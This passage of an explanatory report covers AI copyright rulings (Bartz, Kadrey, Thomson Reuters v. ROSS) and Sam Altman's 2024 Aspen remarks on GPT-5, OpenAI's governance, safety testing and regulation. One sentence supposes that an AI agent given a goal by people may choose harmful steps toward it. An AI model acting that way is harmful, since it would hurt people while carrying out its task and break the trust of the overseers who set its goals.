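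The payments could matter in court because if AI companies routinely buy training material, publishers can argue that free copying deprives them of a real market, which bears on the fourth factor. Patel said the cost of training data "might skyrocket" if courts ruled against fair use. Suleyman acknowledged the uncertainty and said Microsoft would keep paying for high-quality material. When Patel asked about visual artists and film workers, Suleyman talked about the benefits of AI and did not promise them anything.

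### What the courts have decided

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was highly transformative and a fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and he held that fair use did not cover keeping those in a permanent library. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users, so he did not have to decide how such copying would affect the case.

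In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, though mainly because they had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their work. He wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model could flood the market with competing works.

The two judges disagreed on essentially the question Sorkin asked about the 40 books. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a child cannot produce endless works that compete with the books they learned from. Both refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm. That weakens the argument publishers might base on Microsoft's payments, though neither ruling binds other courts.

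Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement did not overturn Alsup's finding on training. It still counts against the "freeware" theory, because anyone with an internet connection could have downloaded the same files for free, and that did not make copying them lawful.

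Unlike the California judges, the first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use sided with the copyright owner, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had used material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to build a competing search tool. The material included headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by Westlaw's editors. Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, and it argued that ROSS then obtained the content through another company, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026).

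On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright. She also found that copying them was not fair use, because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw.

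The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the decision on both fair use and merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

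A newspaper could use the ROSS reasoning against a chatbot that answers questions about the news, since the chatbot's purpose is close to the newspaper's. An AI company would reply that its model also writes code, translates and does many other things that no newspaper does. That reply is strong for the model as a whole but much weaker for a product such as a news summary.

The California rulings therefore support a narrow version of Suleyman's claim, that training on copyrighted work can be fair use. They do not support the idea that anyone may copy whatever is on the open web, and none of the three decisions relied on a social contract. He was right that the courts would have to resolve the grey area, but it is much larger than he suggested because it includes sites that never objected to crawlers as well as those that did.

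The suits against Microsoft and OpenAI come closest to testing his claim, because they concern news articles from the web. Judges have combined the authors' and news publishers' cases in New York, where the Third Circuit's decision is not binding. The cases were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

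## What did Sam Altman say about OpenAI, safety and regulation?

Altman told Lester Holt that AI would improve in steps, that society should help set its limits, and that countries would need to agree on how to regulate it. He gave few details on any of these. His most specific forecast was about GPT-5, OpenAI's next big model, which is what most of the technology press reported.

Altman and Brian Chesky took Holt's questions on Wednesday 26 June 2024, according to Aspen Ideas Festival's *2024 Schedule* (2024). Business Insider's *AI companies need to get society's input* (2024) wrongly puts the interview on Thursday, and Aspen Journalism wrongly calls 26 June a Saturday. The festival later released the recording as a podcast episode. The most useful written account is NBC News Clone's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI tools will shape the future*, an adapted copy of an NBC article. Its main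 quotations match those in other reports. Business Today (2024) covers more subjects but only paraphrases the answers.

The interview attracted much less attention than Suleyman's "freeware" remark the day before. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says GPT-5 could be a "significant leap forward"* highlighted his GPT-5 forecast, and Tom's Guide's *GPT-5 will be a 'significant leap forward' says Sam Altman* and Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates GPT-5 as a “significant leap forward”* repeated it. The Tom's Guide article also quotes Altman on the danger of building AGI "in a basement", but he said that at Stanford University in May.

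### More data and better models

Holt asked about how much data AI models need. Altman replied that a person cannot keep learning forever by reading more textbooks, and that he did not think models would simply need more and more data either. He was unsure how they would keep getting smarter beyond that point, NBC News Clone reported.

The question mattered because models up to GPT-4 had learned mainly by predicting the next word in huge collections of text. Developers had improved them largely by adding text and computing power, and the supply of good human writing is limited.

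OpenAI released one answer 11 weeks later, on 12 September 2024, when its first o1 models appeared. They learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning for a problem, and training makes the approaches that succeed more likely. It can make thousands of different attempts at one maths problem, so it learns from its own work as well as from existing text. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school maths exam with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, its main model at the time of the interview, solved 12%.

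This supports Altman's view that progress did not depend only on more of the same data. But o1 started from a model trained on human writing, and the method works best where a computer can check the answer. Altman also probably knew more than he told Holt. About two weeks after the interview, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, so he had at least one promising approach in mind, even if he could not tell how well it would work.

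Altman also expected GPT-5 to fix GPT-4's weakness in reasoning. He said GPT-4 "can't do much in the way of reasoning" and sometimes made mistakes that a six-year-old would not. He expected GPT-5 to be "a significant leap forward", but added that OpenAI still had a lot of work to do on it. In February 2025 he promised to unify the company's models so that users would no longer have to pick one from a list, according to *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025).

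GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* judged it clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing, but the launch caused a backlash, partly because many users missed GPT-4o. By then, o1 and its successors had already brought much of the improvement in reasoning. Altman's forecast therefore holds up well if GPT-5 is compared with GPT-4, as it was at Aspen, but less well if it is compared with the models people were using just before the launch.

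### AGI, wealth and payment for creators

Altman compared AI to the discovery of agriculture and the machines of the industrial era. He said people would use AI tools to "invent the future", and that by GPT-6 or GPT-7 one person would be able to do far more than before. OpenAI had reached GPT-6 by September 2026.

Altman expected AGI to arrive through a series of thresholds rather than in a single moment, according to Business Today. He said GPT-4 was already helping doctors plan cancer screening and treatment, and later versions might help find cures. He thought even very advanced systems would be tools, not autonomous beings. This offers limited reassurance, because even if people set an AI agent's goal, the agent chooses many of the steps itself and can choose harmful ones.

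Holt reminded him that he had once said AI would create $100 trillion of new wealth. Altman thought that economic growth of 7% a year could achieve this, Aspen Journalism reported. If he meant extra yearly output, the arithmetic works. The world economy produced roughly $110 trillion in 2024, and at 7% a year it would add another $100 trillion in about ten years. At 3%, closer to recent growth, it would take about 22 years. Reaching 7% would be hard. Some fast-developing countries have kept up that rate for decades, but the world as a whole has not. The total also doesn't determine who gets the money, which matters most to the people whose jobs AI might replace. The published accounts contain very little from Altman about them.

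Altman was more careful than Suleyman on copyright. He expected AI to change how people use the internet "somewhat significantly", and said the economic models of the past would have to change too. The Decoder considered OpenAI's payments to selected publishers for news more honest than the approach of Google or the AI search company Perplexity, but warned that OpenAI could become a gatekeeper for the media if it succeeded. Publishers without such deals were already suing OpenAI over copyright.

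In December 2024 Altman said creators needed new ways to earn money from AI and compared the idea to the deals that let American college athletes profit from their names and images, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He offered no specific plan when the subject came up again the following year. OpenAI had announced Media Manager, a tool to let creators keep their work out of training, in May 2024 but had still not released it by then, The Decoder reported.

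### The dismissal and who controls OpenAI

OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, seven months before the interview, and reinstated him less than a week later. Chesky, a friend since their early days in Silicon Valley, helped negotiate his return. On stage Altman called the dismissal "a super painful experience" and Chesky an "enormous help". He later credited Chesky and the investor Ron Conway with saving the company and keeping him from several mistakes, according to *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025).

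In Business Today's paraphrase, Altman linked the episode to anxiety about AI's future and to the old board's worries about where the technology was going. He was optimistic about the new board. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, had given a very different explanation a month earlier. She said that he had withheld information from the board, sometimes lied to it, and not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had made it hard for directors to ensure that the company put safety ahead of profit, according to NBC Connecticut's *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO gave him countless hours of advice*. Her complaint was about whether directors could rely on what Altman told them, not about how dangerous they thought AI was.

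Suleyman had vouched for Altman's sincerity on the Tuesday of the festival, but on the Friday Ari Emanuel, head of the entertainment company Endeavor, attacked it. When Tina Brown asked him about the reassurances that people like Altman give, Emanuel said, "I think he's a con man." He complained that OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and that Altman was now making a lot of money, and he doubted that anyone had properly weighed AI's benefits against its harms.

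Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI at the time, as Business Insider's *One of the most powerful men in entertainment* (2024) noted. Emanuel was a friend of Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI more than $44 million, left in 2018 and tried to sue it earlier in 2024. AI video could also hurt Emanuel's business, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Hollywood tycoon Ari Emanuel blasts OpenAI’s Sam Altman*. In February 2025, Emanuel backed Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI and called Altman a "phony", TheWrap reported in *Ari Emanuel Slams Sam Altman as ‘Phony’ for ‘Cheating’ OpenAI’s Original Mission*.

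Emanuel's point about the nonprofit was still reasonable. In June 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled a business that capped its investors' profits. Three months later, the day after three senior executives resigned, Altman said the company was considering becoming a for-profit (Aspen Ideas Festival, 2024). He said the resignations were unrelated.

OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and retained formal control through its power to appoint the directors. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits, so they now have more to gain from rapid growth than they did when Altman spoke at Aspen.

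### Safety and society's part in it

"We need to learn how to make safe technology," Altman said, adding that building safe products would require "an ongoing dialogue with society". Chesky gave the stronger warning, saying AI companies must not operate in a "black box" while people believed that a few individuals were controlling the future. He thought there would be little to fear if everyone could take part. Although the "black box" phrase is Chesky's, Business Insider's headline attributes the general message to both men.

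Holt asked how to teach values to a computer. Altman replied that the hardest challenge would be agreeing on which values to teach, an answer that Aspen Journalism described as waffling. The point was sensible, but it didn't address Holt's question. Public involvement can help decide what AI should do, but even if a society agreed completely on the values it wanted, developers might still fail to train a model to follow them reliably.

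Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's work on keeping very advanced AI under human control, had left in May 2024. Leike accused Altman of breaking a promise to fund the research, according to Hetzner. Altman then took a leading role in overseeing safety, which conflicted with his job of selling the products. He left the board's safety committee that September, when OpenAI made it an independent body.

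Altman gave one concrete example of caution, saying that OpenAI had spent about eight months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, and that later models might need longer. Testing time seems to have shrunk instead. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers were getting only days to check new OpenAI models for dangers, compared with months for GPT-4. Automated tests can do some of the work faster, but a few days leave little time to find problems that nobody expected. Altman had told Holt that people might misuse AI in ways OpenAI had not yet noticed, and he called some misuse, such as deepfakes, "inevitable".

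Holt also raised Sky, a ChatGPT voice that many listeners thought sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI had withdrawn it and said the voice belonged to someone else. Holt asked if OpenAI would back this up by letting people hear the woman it had hired. Altman promised only to support her if she wanted to talk about it, NBC News Clone reported.

### Regulation, and whether AI is a race

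Altman credited Chesky with making him take politics seriously. After ChatGPT's release, Chesky met with him for about three hours every other week and listed what he was getting wrong. Chesky told him he was not thinking enough about policy, and advised him on hiring a policy team and planning a regulatory strategy, according to Skift's *How Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky Influenced OpenAI's Regulatory Stance* (2024). Altman said the advice was "almost always right".

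Chesky had learned this from Airbnb's fights with cities over short-term rentals, so for AI he proposed a "transnational group or body" to keep countries in agreement, partly so that entrepreneurs would not "have to comply with 200 different laws". Altman agreed that the world would need a global framework.

Companies have good reason to want a single set of rules whether it is strict or weak, so OpenAI's response to a particular law is more revealing. In August 2024, two months after the interview, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models. It argued that such rules should come from the federal government. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about requiring government approval in advance, as Cruz said Europe did, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, Altman had suggested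 that Congress create an agency to license powerful models. Favouring global rules is consistent with opposing a patchwork of local ones, but by 2025 he had also turned against advance approval, one of the strongest powers a national regulator could have.

Cruz had framed his question around winning a race. At Aspen, Altman had rejected that description, saying, "I don't think of it as a race." He allowed that countries might race one day, but said everyone at the companies felt "the need to get this right". Aspen Ideas itself wrote in its description of his session that ChatGPT had "set off a race to dominate the digital future".

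OpenAI has since put more emphasis on the need for time. In a 2026 discussion on its community forum, one speaker argued that the public and its leaders make better decisions when they have longer to debate them, according to OpenAI's transcript. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development that September, and that OpenAI decided to delay going public. Researchers told Huo that the leading companies were too focused on racing and that safety was falling behind.

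Altman's call for a slowdown went further than anything he is reported to have said at Aspen, and it fits badly with his claim that the companies were not racing. The usual reason to ask the whole industry to slow down is that any company slowing down alone expects the others to overtake it.
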